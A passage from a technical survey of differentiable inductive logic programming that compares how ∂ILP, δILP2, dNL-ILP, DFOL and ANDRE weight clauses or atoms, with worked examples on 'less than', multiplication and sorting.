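Both pairs contain the base clause, so the atoms for neighbouring numbers get the value 1 immediately. In round 2, only the correct pair derives lt(0,2), which therefore gets 0.8. In round 3, the correct pair derives lt(0,3) from lt(1,3), which has the value 0.8, and the average reduces this to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Meanwhile, lt(0,2) rises to 0.96 because the system derives it again.

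Most of the remaining error comes from the longest chain, lt(0,3), which has a loss of about 0.45, compared with 0.04 for lt(0,2) and zero for lt(0,1). Neighbouring pairs of numbers don't help identify the correct recursive clause, since the base clause already accounts for them. If gradient descent raises the probability of the correct clause pair to 0.9, the value of lt(0,3) rises to 0.81 and its loss falls by more than half.

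The same multiplication weakens the signal early in training. If the correct pair had a probability of 0.1, its contribution to lt(0,3) would be 0.01, and longer chains would get even less.

Evans and Grefenstette train ∂ILP for 6,000 steps, starting from random weights, which affect the results considerably on the harder tasks. Each step uses a random selection of examples and can also use one of several sets of background facts. For example, to learn to recognise nodes on a cycle, ∂ILP trains on two graphs, so it is less likely to rely on an accidental feature of one of them.

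### What templates and metarules leave open

Each learned predicate has its own table of weights. In every round, ∂ILP averages the conclusions for each predicate separately and then updates them all together. The "even" task needs two tables, one for even and one for an invented predicate, pred, which has two arguments. Evans and Grefenstette give this template:

| Clause | Extra variables | Learned predicates in the body |
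|---|---|---|
| even, base clause | 0 | no |
| even, recursive clause | 1 | yes |
| pred, only clause | 1 | no |

The same pruning rules as before leave 3 × 38 = 114 pairs of clauses for even and 39 clauses for pred. The two tables therefore hold 153 weights, which cover 114 × 39 = 4,446 programs. One of these is the program in which pred means "plus two".

Metagol's three metarules for this task, from the previous section, restrict the program differently.

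| | Metagol's metarules | ∂ILP's template |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the variables | fixed | open |
| Predicate in the recursive call | the same as in the head | any learned predicate |
| Number of invented predicates | open, grows with the clause limit | fixed at one |
| Number of clauses | open, Metagol raises the limit as needed | fixed at three |
| Rounds of inference | no fixed number | fixed at T |

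The first two rows show the difference described in the previous section, that ∂ILP needs less guidance. Its template also compares well with the mode declarations that many older systems use to name the predicates allowed in heads and bodies. For "even", the paper lists seven such declarations, one of which specifies which argument of pred must be the new variable.

Metagol has the advantage in the other rows. A ∂ILP user has to know in advance how many helper predicates the solution needs and how many arguments each takes. This choice can determine which solution is possible. The template above leads to "plus two", while ∂ILP's solution with "odd" needs a template whose invented predicate takes one argument. Evans and Grefenstette report the two versions of "even" as separate tasks.

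### Trying every template

Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of existing ILP systems, including their own. They tried to remove this need by generating templates automatically, starting with the smallest.

For this they needed an order that eventually reaches every template, even though the numbers of variables, predicates and rounds have no upper limit. They used Cantor's pairing function, which gives every pair of whole numbers its own number. Applied repeatedly, it does the same for longer lists, and such a list can describe a template. They then ran different templates in batches on a large cluster of machines.

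Starting with small templates and moving to larger ones made hand-written templates unnecessary, but it required what the ∂ILP paper describes as a massive amount of computation. Metagol and Popper also start small and raise their limits, but each failed limit takes only one search. In ∂ILP, each template needs a full training run. A failed run does not prove that the template is wrong, as an exhausted search in Popper would, because the starting weights may have been unlucky.

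### Why ∂ILP weights pairs of clauses

Giving each clause its own weight would require far fewer weights, with 8 + 58 = 66 instead of 464 for the "less than" task. Evans and Grefenstette tried this first but reluctantly gave it up because training on harder tasks got stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

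They blame how the simpler model combines two clauses for the same predicate. It takes a weighted average of the candidates for each clause, then keeps only the larger of the two averages. Suppose the candidates for the base clause give lt(0,1) an average value of 0.6, and those for the recursive clause give it 0.5. The result is 0.6, and a small change to the recursive clause's weights doesn't affect it, so this example provides no gradient for those weights.

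With weights on pairs of clauses, ∂ILP takes the maximum within each pair and then averages the results. Suppose the two clauses independently give lt(0,1) the value 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise give it 0. The result is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which changes if either probability changes, so both clauses now receive a training signal.

A table of clause pairs can also represent choices that depend on each other. For example, two definitions may each be correct while mixtures of their clauses are wrong. The table can give each correct definition a probability of 0.5 and the mixtures zero, which is impossible with a separate weight for each clause.

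Later work suggests that weighting pairs is not always necessary. In *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples*, Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto (2021) use a separate set of weights over the same list of candidate clauses for each clause the program should contain. For a list-membership task with 12 candidate clauses and a two-clause program, this takes 24 weights instead of 144. They combine the clauses with a smooth version of the maximum, but their setting makes it almost identical to the ordinary maximum, so the smoothing alone is unlikely to explain their success.

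A better list of candidates probably helped. Shindo and colleagues generate it by beam search, which starts with a very general clause, makes it more specific in several ways, and keeps only the versions that entail the most positive examples. This search could easily discard recursive clauses, which derive nothing without a base case. In their tasks, though, the background contains simple facts about the target, such as that a is a member of the list [a], so a recursive clause can derive new facts from these.

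### Weighting clauses or single atoms

*Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk) distinguishes three ways to assign weights. The grandparent task illustrates how they differ, using an invented "parent" predicate defined by one clause for mothers and one for fathers.

- Per template, as in ∂ILP, there is one weight for the whole definition, "mother or father".
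- Per clause, the mother clause and the father clause have separate weights.
- Per literal, each atom in each clause body has its own weight. ("Literal" here just means a body atom.)

In the 2022 version of the paper, Purgał and colleagues describe their system, δILP2, which gives each literal its own weights. A definition has two clauses with two body atoms each, so there are four places to fill. With three variables, a predicate's two arguments can be chosen in nine ways, so each predicate gives nine candidate atoms. In each of the four places, δILP2 takes a weighted average of all the candidates. It then multiplies the two averages in each body, takes the maximum over the third variable, and takes the maximum of the two clauses.

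∂ILP averages the conclusions of complete definitions, while δILP2 averages the parts before combining them, so no complete clause in δILP2 has its own weight during training. Suppose δILP2 gives inc(A,C) a weight of 0.7 and inc(C,A) a weight of 0.3 at one position in the clause body. When A = 0 and C = 1, only inc(A,C) is true, so the weighted average is 0.7. δILP2 then multiplies this by the average for the other atom in the body.

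A count without pruning shows a large saving. The middle column assumes that inc and lt are the only predicates, and the last assumes 150 learned predicates and two given ones.

| Weights | "Less than" alone | 150 learned predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Per template | 104,976 | about 525 trillion |
| Per clause | 648 | about 561 million |
| Per literal | 72 | 820,800 |

The first figure for "less than" is much higher than 464 because it includes every choice of two predicates and every arrangement of three variables in both clauses. ∂ILP's narrower templates exclude most of these combinations in advance.

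However, weights per literal do not directly represent which atoms belong together, and a mixture of atoms may fit the examples even though no single choice from it does. Evans and Grefenstette moved from weighting clauses to weighting pairs of clauses to preserve this kind of information, whereas δILP2 moves in the opposite direction, to weighting individual literals.

### Many generic templates

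Purgał and colleagues accept this drawback so that they can drop the specialised templates. In δILP2 every learned predicate has the same generic template, with two clauses, two body atoms per clause, three variables and no restriction on which predicates the bodies use. The user specifies only how many helper predicates to provide, not which clause is recursive or how the helpers depend on each other.

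The system then provides far more predicates than the task needs. The main experiments use 150 templates, each for a different predicate, but one correct program for multiples of five uses only five invented predicates.

So many spare predicates would be a serious problem for Metagol, whose search space grows with every extra name. Purgał and colleagues argue that gradient descent, by contrast, often works better with more dimensions. Spare predicates let it develop many potentially useful helpers at the same time. In their experiments, more templates led to more successful runs, and the gain was greater than restarting a small system many times would explain.

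Larger programs can need longer derivations, so δILP2 runs 25 rounds of forward chaining. It also replaces the probabilistic sum between rounds with the maximum, because the original formula made the gradients vanishingly small over many rounds. Positive and negative examples each contribute half of the loss, even when one group is larger.

The generic templates also remove a safeguard against memorising the examples. ∂ILP has almost no room to memorise them, and Evans and Grefenstette write that it is "doomed to generalise". But with enough invented predicates, a program can define "is 2", "is 4" and so on by counting up from zero, then list the even numbers it has seen. Purgał and colleagues found that this rarely happened, possibly because short general programs are more common in the search space. They still check each program on new data. For "even", they train on numbers up to 10 and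 test on numbers up to 20.

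## Learning which atoms belong in a rule with neural logic networks

dNL-ILP does not list clauses before training. It lists only the atoms that could appear in a rule body, and learns how far each one belongs there. ("dNL" stands for "differentiable neural logic".) δILP2 also weights single atoms, but each of its rules has exactly two places in the body, and the candidates compete for them. In dNL-ILP each atom has its own independent weight, so a body can end up with one atom, two or six.

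### Membership weights

Every possible body atom has a membership weight m between 0 and 1. Payani and Fekri compute it from an unrestricted number w, which is what training adjusts:

m = sigmoid(cw) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cw))

The constant c is at least 1, and a larger c makes m change more sharply with w. With c = 1, m is 0.12 when w = −2, 0.5 when w = 0 and 0.99 when w = 5.

If the atom has the truth value x, it contributes the factor

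1 − m(1 − x)

to the body. When m is 1, this factor equals x, so the body depends fully on the atom. When m is 0, the factor is 1 whatever x is, so the atom has no effect. The value of the body is the product of the factors for all the candidate atoms, which makes it a soft "and" over the atoms that belong to the rule.

Payani and Fekri also tried choosing atoms with a softmax, as ∂ILP does with clauses. This requires the user to know in advance how many atoms the body needs, and training was very slow when there were many candidates. An ordinary artificial neuron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, can also compute "and". But its threshold has to rise with every atom it includes, so the weights and the threshold must change together. Payani (2020) reports in *Differentiable Neural Logic Networks and Their Application onto Inductive Logic Programming* that such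 neurons are hard to train on difficult problems and that their weights are hard to read as logic.

### Combining bodies into a set of rules

A predicate usually needs more than one rule, so dNL-ILP computes several bodies side by side and joins them with a soft "or". This "or" has its own membership weights, one for each rule. If the bodies have the values x1, x2 and so on, the result is

1 − (1 − m1x1)(1 − m2x2)…

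A rule with m = 0 drops out, and a single rule with m = 1 and a true body makes the whole expression true. An "or" of several "ands" is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The two rules for "less than" become

inc(A,B) or (lt(A,C) and inc(C,B))

For the three-variable rule, dNL-ILP can represent all 262,144 subsets of the 18 candidate atoms, not just the 153 pairs that ∂ILP is limited to before pruning. Payani allowed four rules for this task, which requires 72 weights for the atoms (18 per rule) and 4 for the rules, or 76 in total. The 72 atom weights can represent 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21, ways to choose the four bodies. In the trained network, two of the rules had a weight of zero in the "or", because the task needs only two.

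Some formulas are long in this form. For example, "(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and …" with n variables needs 2^(n/2) rules. In such cases, the user can reverse the two layers so that the network learns an "and" of "ors". To use negated atoms, the network only needs 1 − x as an extra input for each x, which doubles the number of weights for atoms.

An ordinary neural network could in principle learn the same formulas. Payani and Fekri (2019), in *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks*, compared one with a neural logic network on random logical formulas with ten inputs. When zeros and ones were equally common in the training data, both networks soon made no errors on 1,000 test cases. When three quarters of the inputs were ones, the logic network again reached zero errors, but the ordinary network still made occasional mistakes after an hour of training. Rare mistakes matter more with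 recursion, because each round of forward chaining builds on the results of the last.

### One training step

dNL-ILP uses the same network in every round of forward chaining. For "less than", a training step runs as follows:

1. Set the four inc facts to 1 and all other ground atoms to 0.
2. Pick a ground atom, such as lt(0,2). This fixes A at 0 and B at 2, but C can still be any of the five constants.
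3. For each value of C, look up the current truth values of all 18 candidate atoms and pass them through the network.
4. Combine the five results with each other and with the old value of lt(0,2), using the probabilistic sum.
5. Do the same for all 25 lt atoms, then start the next round with the new values.
6. After t_max rounds, compare the values of the lt atoms with the labels, using the same cross-entropy loss as ∂ILP.
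7. Adjust every w to reduce the loss.

For the last step, Payani and Fekri use Adam, a common form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and sets a separate step size for each weight. The learning rate, which scales all the steps, is usually 0.001. The program computes the substitutions in parallel, with lookup tables it prepares before training.

Step 4 combines the values over C with the probabilistic sum, so weak results add up, whereas ∂ILP takes the maximum. If a wrong rule gives a negative example the value 0.1 for each of five constants, the total is 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41. With 40 constants it would be 0.99. Training therefore has to push the value of a wrong body very close to zero before the negative examples get the correct values.

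The user can also change how step 4 combines the old value with the new one. Joining them with "and" expresses "for all". Payani and Fekri used this option to learn array indexing. Keeping only the new value suits relations that change from one moment to the next.

Because every round uses the same weights, a trained network can run for more rounds than it had in training. Payani and Fekri tested this on a different task, in which a network repairs a damaged message by repeatedly exchanging information between its parts. They trained a logic network and an ordinary network with three rounds. The ordinary network made fewer errors at three rounds, but with more rounds it got worse while the logic network kept improving. This suggests that the logic network had learned a step that was correct at any stage, as a recursive rule must be.

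### How examples add and remove atoms

If the membership weight m of one atom changes slightly, the value of the body changes at the rate

−(1 − x) × (the product of the other factors)

This derivative is never positive, so raising a membership cannot increase the value of the body. It is zero if the atom is true, so for a given substitution only the false atoms receive a training signal. Training lowers these atoms' memberships when the rules miss a positive example and raises them when the rules derive a negative example.

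Suppose the recursive rule is so far just lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C). With C = 2, it derives the negative example lt(1,0). The candidates inc(C,B) and inc(A,B) stand for inc(2,0) and inc(1,0) here, which are both false, so both memberships rise. In the positive example lt(0,3), inc(A,B) stands for inc(0,3), which is false whatever C is, so its membership falls again. But inc(C,B) is true when C = 2, so the rule can include it and still derive lt(0,3).

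Training therefore depends on negative examples to make a rule specific. Payani and Fekri argue that a single layer always converges if the steps are small enough and every training batch contains negative examples. That argument does not cover two layers repeated over several rounds, where one rule's errors change the inputs of another.

### Choosing the starting weights

A product of many factors below 1 can be very small. For example, suppose A = 0, B = 2 and C = 1, and the system has derived lt for all neighbouring numbers after one correct round. Four of the 18 candidates are then true: inc(A,C), inc(C,B), lt(A,C) and lt(C,B). Each of the other 14 is false and contributes the factor 1 − m. If every m is 0.5, the body's value is 0.5^14, or about 0.00006, although both atoms of the correct rule are true. If every m is 0.1, the value is 0.9^14, or about 0.23.

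The problem gets worse with more candidates. The next table compares this case with a task in which 170 candidates are false, roughly the number of candidates in the sorting task below.

| Starting value of every m | Body with 14 false atoms | Body with 170 false atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (w = 0) | 0.00006 | 7 × 10^−52 |
| 0.27 (w = −1) | 0.012 | 7 × 10^−24 |
| 0.12 (w = −2) | 0.17 | 4 × 10^−10 |
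| 0.001 (w = −6.9) | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The gradients shrink along with the body's value because they contain almost the same product. The cross-entropy loss and Adam partly compensate. For a positive example, the gradient of the loss includes a division by the predicted value, and Adam takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients. This may be why Payani and Fekri describe very slow progress at the start rather than complete failure. But neither the loss nor Adam can recover a value that the computer has rounded to zero. The 32-bit numbers common in neural-network training cannot represent positive values below about 10^−45, so the first value in the last column would become exactly zero and provide no gradient.

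Most memberships should therefore start near zero, and lower still when there are more candidates. But if they all start very low, the rule's body is almost empty, and a rule with an empty body is true of everything. With every m at 0.001, a single rule would give all 25 lt atoms a value near 1 after one round. Training would then have to use the negative examples to raise memberships and build the body.

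The weights also have to differ. If every m were 0.1, one rule would give both lt(0,2) and lt(2,0) the value 0.58 after one round, because nothing would distinguish A from B. Rules that started out identical would also receive identical updates and stay identical.

Payani and Fekri describe two ways to initialize the weights. One sets a few randomly chosen memberships close to 1 and the rest to about 0.001, which gives each rule a short random body. The other draws each w from a normal distribution with a negative mean. Payani suggests a mean of −1 or −2, depending on the number of candidates. Judging by the table, even −2 would be too high for 170 false atoms if all the weights stayed close to the mean. Payani and Fekri report that random weights with a mean of zero also worked on moderately sized tasks.

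*Logic of Hypotheses* avoids the shrinking product by using the minimum for "and". With every m at 0.5, the body in the example would have the value 0.5 however many atoms were false. But as Evans and Grefenstette found, the minimum passes the gradient to only one atom at a time, so training can get stuck. *Logic of Hypotheses* therefore adds random noise to the weights at every step, which makes gradient descent behave more like a random local search.

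### Removing unnecessary atoms

A trained rule can contain atoms that it does not need. Payani gives this version of the base rule for "less than" as an example:

```
lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B), inc(A,C)
```

The second atom makes no difference, because C can always take the same value as B. The program fits every example, so the loss and its gradient are zero and training does not remove the atom.

The same atom would be harmful in the recursive rule. If inc(A,C) belonged fully to it, C could only be the number after A, and the rule would never derive lt(0,3). Suppose instead that the atom's membership is 0.3 and the program is otherwise correct. The value of lt(0,3) is then 0.7 when the rule first derives it, and lt(0,4), which depends on lt(0,3), gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in the next round. The longest chain produces the largest error, and gradient descent reduces it by lowering the membership. Training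 thus removes only the atoms that prevent a positive example from being derived.

Payani and Fekri remove the remaining unneeded atoms after training. They change each membership of 1 to 0 in turn, and drop the atom if the loss stays the same. Payani also describes a training penalty that applies when the memberships in a rule's body add up to more than a limit set by the user. The penalty has a very small weight, so that it matters only once the rules fit the examples.

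Near the end of training, memberships can take a long time to reach 0 or 1. Once the loss falls below a threshold, Payani and Fekri speed this up by repeatedly multiplying each w by a number such as 1.2, which moves every m away from 0.5. The section on extracting rules covers how far the resulting rules can be trusted.

### Learning a helper predicate

dNL-ILP can invent predicates if the user declares them. Each invented predicate gets a network of its own, and training adjusts all the networks together. Payani's example is the task of finding the nodes that lie on a cycle in a graph. The graph has eleven nodes, six of them on a cycle, and the only given predicate is edge. Payani declared one helper, aux, with two arguments and up to four rules. One run produced

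```
circular(A) ← aux(A,A)
aux(A,B) ← edge(A,C), aux(C,B)
aux(A,B) ← edge(A,B)
```

None of the examples mention aux, but the network learned to define it as "there is a path from A to B". This definition is the "less than" program with edge in place of inc. Another run produced the same definition of aux with a different final rule, circular(A) ← edge(A,B), aux(B,A). The two programs are equivalent, since a node lies on a cycle exactly when one of its edges leads to a node with a path back to it.

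### Multiplication

∂ILP cannot learn multiplication as a single relation, because mul(A,B,C), which means that A times B is C, has three arguments. Payani and Fekri set it as a test for dNL-ILP, using the numbers 0 to 6 and three given predicates: zero, inc and add. They allowed five variables, four rules and eight rounds of forward chaining. One of the programs that dNL-ILP found is

```
mul(A,B,C) ← zero(B), zero(C)
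mul(A,B,C) ← inc(D,B), mul(A,D,E), add(E,A,C)
```

Under the first rule, anything times 0 is 0. Under the second, A times B is C if A times the number before B is E, and E plus A is C. To derive 2 × 3 = 6, forward chaining first derives 2 × 0 = 0, 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. The two rules are the standard recursive definition of multiplication, so they hold for all natural numbers if add does, although training used no numbers above 6.

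With five variables, there are 5 possible atoms for zero, 25 for inc, and 125 each for add and mul, or 280 in total. Those atoms form about 3.6 million three-atom bodies, one of which is the body of the recursive rule. dNL-ILP needs only 280 weights per rule and 1,124 for the whole network.

The number of rounds was not much larger than needed. The rules derive 1 × 6 = 6 only in round 7, because each round increases B by one. With a limit of six rounds, the correct program would have missed a positive example.

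Payani's dissertation gives a solution to the same task that includes a third rule, mul(A,B,C) ← mul(B,A,C). The rule is true because the order of multiplication does not matter, but the other two rules make it unnecessary. Removing atoms one at a time cannot eliminate it, because its body has only one atom, and without that atom the rule would make every mul atom true. The rule is harmless in forward chaining, but Prolog could keep swapping A and B forever.

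The given predicate add is a large part of the solution, but dNL-ILP can learn that as well. Payani and Fekri first had it learn addition on the numbers 0 to 5 from zero, inc and an equality predicate, eq. The learned program should read

```
add(A,B,C) ← zero(B), eq(A,C)
add(A,B,C) ← add(A,D,E), inc(D,B), inc(E,C)
```

The last atom appears in the paper as inc(C,E), which is presumably a misprint because it would make 2 + 1 equal to 1. Payani and Fekri then supplied addition as background knowledge for learning multiplication, so they chose the order of the two tasks themselves, as in the work of Magiera and colleagues.

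### Sorting

The sorting task is to learn a predicate sort(A,B) that is true when B is the sorted version of A. The constants are the 40 lists that contain one, two or three different letters from a, b, c and d. Payani and Fekri supplied the comparisons gt (greater than), lte (less than or equal to) and eq (equal to), and two functions that return the "head" and "tail" of a list. The rules make sense only if the head, A_H, is the list A without its last element and the tail, A_t, is that last element. In most programming languages, the head is the first element and the tail is the rest.

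One learned program has these two rules, with the atoms arranged to match the steps below:

```
sort(A,B) ← sort(A_H,C), lte(C_t,A_t), eq(A_t,B_t), eq(B_H,C)
sort(A,B) ← sort(A_H,C), gt(C_t,A_t), eq(B_t,C_t),
            eq(A_t,D_t), eq(D_H,C_H), sort(D,B_H)
```

Both rules first sort everything except the last element of A and call the result C. If the last element of A is at least as large as the last element of C, the first rule puts it at the end. Otherwise the second rule applies. For the list [c,a,b], it works as follows:

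1. A_H is [c,a], which sorts to C = [a,c].
2. The last element of C is c, which is greater than b, so c becomes the last element of B.
3. D is C with its last element replaced by b, which gives [a,b].
4. D sorts to [a,b], which becomes the first part of B.
5. B is therefore [a,b,c].

This is a form of insertion sort, which adds one element at a time to a sorted list. The recursion is more complicated than in multiplication because the second rule uses sort twice, on different lists.

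Neither rule is a base case, so forward chaining from the comparisons alone would derive nothing. If the program also has the facts that each one-element list is its own sorted version, it sorts lists of any length. Payani and Fekri list no such facts or rule, so either the background contained them or the paper leaves out part of the program. The paper reports no test on lists of four or more elements.

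dNL-ILP had 176 candidate atoms to choose from. This matches a count by type: the four variables and their first parts give eight lists, and their last elements give four letters. Eight lists allow 64 atoms for sort and 64 for eq, and four letters allow 16 each for eq, gt and lte. A body of six atoms from this list is one of about 38 billion, while dNL-ILP needs 176 weights per rule.

### Could other solvers learn to sort?

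Payani and Fekri conclude from these numbers that no existing ILP solver can learn such a program. Their earlier paper, *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks*, limited the claim to neural solvers. That is much easier to defend, because the neural solver ∂ILP allows only two body atoms and two arguments per predicate, and has no functions for taking lists apart.

The wider claim does not account for existing work on search. Payani and Fekri cite Cropper and Muggleton's 2015 paper *Learning Efficient Logical Robot Strategies Involving Composable Objects*, in which an extension of Metagol learned recursive sorting strategies. It favoured strategies that took fewer steps, so it could prefer a method like quicksort to a slower one. The system was given metarules and suitable robot actions, so it solved a different version of the problem, but an ILP solver could already learn to sort four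 years earlier.

Cropper and Morel later tested Popper, a search-based system, on list tasks that included a similar but easier one, recognising whether a list is already in order. Popper learned a recursive program for this without metarules. The task is easier because the program has to examine only one list and does not have to relate it to another.

The figure of 38 billion bodies assumes a solver that tries every set of six atoms, which neither Metagol nor Popper does. The count also depends on how the user states the problem. With a helper predicate insert, which puts an element into its place in a sorted list, the recursive rule for sort(A,B) needs only three conditions: A consists of a shorter list and a last element, the shorter list sorts to C, and inserting the last element into C gives B. A solver that can invent insert, or that learns it first as a separate task, does not need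 to find a six-atom rule for sort.

However, the exact problem that Payani and Fekri set is hard for a solver like Popper. Popper's rules have no functions, so they would need a three-argument predicate to split each list into its two parts. The second sorting rule would then need seven body atoms and nine variables. The bound from the section on Popper grows very quickly with both numbers, and Popper cannot find recursive rules one at a time.

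The evidence shows only that dNL-ILP found long recursive rules for sorting without being given a pattern for their form. Payani and Fekri do not report trying Metagol or any other search system on the task, so whether one could have found the rules from the same facts remains untested.

### What the user still decides

Payani and Fekri write that dNL-ILP learns recursion without predefined metarules and practically removes the need for rule templates. The first claim is accurate, since the set-up for multiplication does not specify that mul should appear in the body of its own rule, how the variables should link the atoms or how many atoms a body should have. But the user still makes a number of choices, as the four tasks show.

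| Task | Variables | Maximum number of rules | Supplied by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Less than" | 3 | 4 | inc |
| Nodes on a cycle | 3 | 4 for the helper, 2 for the target | edge, one helper with two arguments |
| Multiplication | 5 | 4 | zero, inc, add |
| Sorting | 4, plus their parts | 4 | gt, lte, eq, two list functions |

The number of variables limits which rules are possible, as in ∂ILP and Popper. For "less than", adding a fourth variable would raise the number of candidate atoms from 18 to 32 and the number of possible bodies from 262,144 to about 4.3 billion. It would also multiply the number of substitutions by five.

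The number of rules is only a maximum, so setting it too high usually does no harm. Payani and Fekri advise starting with an arbitrary number and raising it if the program cannot explain all the examples. But as with ∂ILP, users cannot tell from a failed run whether the limits were too tight or the starting weights were unlucky.

The user has to declare each helper predicate, its number of arguments and its variables, as in ∂ILP. Like ∂ILP, dNL-ILP cannot put constants in rules, so the multiplication task needs the predicate zero. For the larger relational datasets in the dissertation, Payani wrote some helper rules by hand, partly to limit the number of variables.

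The background knowledge is probably the most influential choice. In the sorting task, the functions that separate a list from its last element favor rules that handle one element at a time, and lte and gt provide the two cases those rules need. So even without metarules, dNL-ILP does not learn from examples alone. Search systems get the same kind of help from their background predicates.

Payani and Fekri support their case against metarules with the 20 tasks from the ∂ILP paper. They report that dNL-ILP solved all 20, though they do not give the number of runs, and that Metagol failed on three: recognising relatives in a family tree, connected nodes in a graph, and nodes on a cycle. They attribute these failures to the lack of carefully chosen metarules.

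That explanation is incomplete. As the aux example shows, the program for connected nodes has the same form as the one for "less than", so a metarule that works for one task can express the other. Yet according to the same table, Metagol learns "less than" every time. The difference may come from the data, because a path in a graph can return to its starting node, while counting up from a number never leads back to it. On a graph with a cycle, a backward-chaining system such as Metagol can follow the same edges forever. dNL-ILP uses forward chaining with a fixed number of rounds, which always stops. This would give it an advantage on these tasks that is unrelated to metarules.

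## Training on single inference steps instead of whole derivations

∂ILP and dNL-ILP run their rules for several rounds of forward chaining and compare the final values with the labels. A second group of systems also works without rule templates, but trains on one round at a time. These systems turn the facts and examples into a table with one column for each possible body atom and a label for the head. They then learn the rules as a classifier that predicts the label from the columns.

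*Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) introduced this table in a system called DFOL. *A differentiable first-order rule learner for inductive logic programming* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) presented its successor, DFORL, which needs only the number of variables from the user. ANDRE, by Sharifi and colleagues, uses the same kind of table but learns from it differently.

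### From facts to a table

For "less than" with the variables A, B and C, DFOL considers every atom whose arguments are two different variables, except the head lt(A,B). Three variables form six ordered pairs, so there are six inc atoms and five lt atoms, or 11 columns. (dNL-ILP had 18 candidates because it also allows the head and atoms such as inc(A,A).)

Each row stands for one choice of constants. A takes the values that come first in some positive example (0 to 3), B takes those that come second (1 to 4), and C can be any of the five constants. This gives 80 rows. DFOL drops the three rows in which every column is false, which leaves 77. Four of them look like this, with five of the 11 columns:

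| A, B, C | inc(A,B) | inc(A,C) | inc(C,B) | lt(A,C) | lt(C,B) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The label is 1 if lt(A,B) is a positive example, and DFOL treats every other pair as negative.

The values in the lt columns also come from the labelled examples. DFOL sets a body atom to 1 if its ground version is among the training facts, which include the positive examples. In the second row, lt(A,C) is 1 because the user listed lt(0,2) as a positive example, not because a rule derived it. ANDRE's table also has ordinary columns for recursive atoms, and neither system unrolls a chain of inference during training.

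*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem as finding a program that turns one set of true atoms into another in a single round of inference. For "less than", the first set contains the four inc facts and all ten true lt atoms, and the second contains just the ten lt atoms. The paper's system, NeurRL, learns no recursive rules because its rule bodies describe only patterns in a sequence and where they occur.

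The third row in the table has label 1, but neither of the correct rules applies when C = 4. The table keeps each value of C as a separate example, whereas dNL-ILP combines the results for all values before comparing them with the label. The correct program from the first section accounts for only 26 of the 50 rows with label 1. Gao and colleagues rely on the neural network to tolerate the unexplained rows. They then judge each extracted rule by its precision, the share of rows satisfying its body that have label 1. Both correct rules have a precision of 1.

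### What one step makes easier

Long chains give only a weak signal early in unrolled training, as described in the section on ∂ILP. In single-step training, lt(0,3) is already 1 in the table when the classifier predicts lt(0,4). A recursive rule with a tenth of its full effect therefore contributes 0.1 to each of lt(0,2), lt(0,3) and lt(0,4), so long chains give as strong a signal as short ones.

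The user also doesn't have to choose a number of rounds, and a mistake in one prediction cannot spread to the next. Since no row depends on another, the system can train on the rows in any order and in batches of any size.

### Labels for intermediate facts

In return, the user has to label the intermediate facts. Suppose the list of positive examples omits lt(0,2). The rule lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C), inc(C,B) can then no longer derive lt(0,3), because lt(0,2) has the value 0 in the table. The rule also predicts lt(0,2), which the table now counts as negative. Before the omission, six rows satisfied the rule's body and all had label 1. Now five do, and one of them has label 0, so the precision falls to 0.8. On small, clean tasks DFOL keeps only rules with a precision of 1, so it would discard the correct rule because of one missing label.

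An unrolled system could derive lt(0,2) on the way to lt(0,3) even if lt(0,2) were left out of the loss. The benchmark tasks for DFOL and ANDRE list every true pair, so no intermediate fact is missing. For "less than" on the numbers 0 to 9, that is 45 positive examples.

### Normalised weights in DFOL and DFORL

DFOL stores its rules as a matrix with one row per rule and one column per candidate atom. The weights in each row should add up to 1, and a rule's body counts as true if the weighted sum of its atoms reaches 1. For the recursive rule above, lt(A,C) and inc(C,B) could each have a weight of 0.5. If only one of them is true, the sum is 0.5 and the rule does not apply.

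The threshold stays at 1 when the body gains an atom, unlike an ordinary neuron's threshold, because the weights shrink instead. A steep sigmoid replaces the hard threshold so that training has a gradient, and the probabilistic sum, a form of "or", combines the rules. DFORL also uses a smooth threshold and the probabilistic sum.

Two additional losses replace part of what a template would specify. One penalises a rule if a variable in its head is missing from its body. The other penalises a rule if any other variable occurs exactly once, because that variable connects nothing.

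### Include, negate or leave out

For each candidate atom in each rule, ANDRE has three options. It can include the atom, include its negation or leave it out. Each option has a weight, and a softmax turns the three weights into probabilities p1, p2 and p3. If the atom has the value x, the options have the values x, 1 − x and 1. Leaving an atom out counts as 1 because adding something true to an "and" changes nothing. ANDRE multiplies each value by its probability and combines the results with the probabilistic sum:

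1 − (1 − p1x)(1 − p2(1 − x))(1 − p3)

If an atom has probability 0.8 of being included in a rule, 0.1 of being included in negated form and 0.1 of being left out, it contributes 0.82 when true and 0.19 when false. An atom and its negation compete for probability in ANDRE, whereas dNL-ILP gives them independent weights, so a rule could include both and never apply.

ANDRE combines the atoms in a rule's body by taking a weighted average of their values, with the weight of a value v proportional to e^(−βv). The experiments use β = 20, which makes small values dominate. The weighted average of 0.8 and 0.9 is then 0.81, close to the minimum, while their product is 0.72. A sigmoid then pushes the result towards 0 or 1. ANDRE joins the rules using weights proportional to e^(βv) instead, which approximates the maximum.

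Sharifi and colleagues tested these operators by learning non-recursive rules from synthetic data with uncertain inputs. Average test accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for products. The choice of operator probably matters less for a table of zeros and ones like the one above, because the product and the minimum are equal once the system has settled on which atoms to include.

### Keeping the rules well formed

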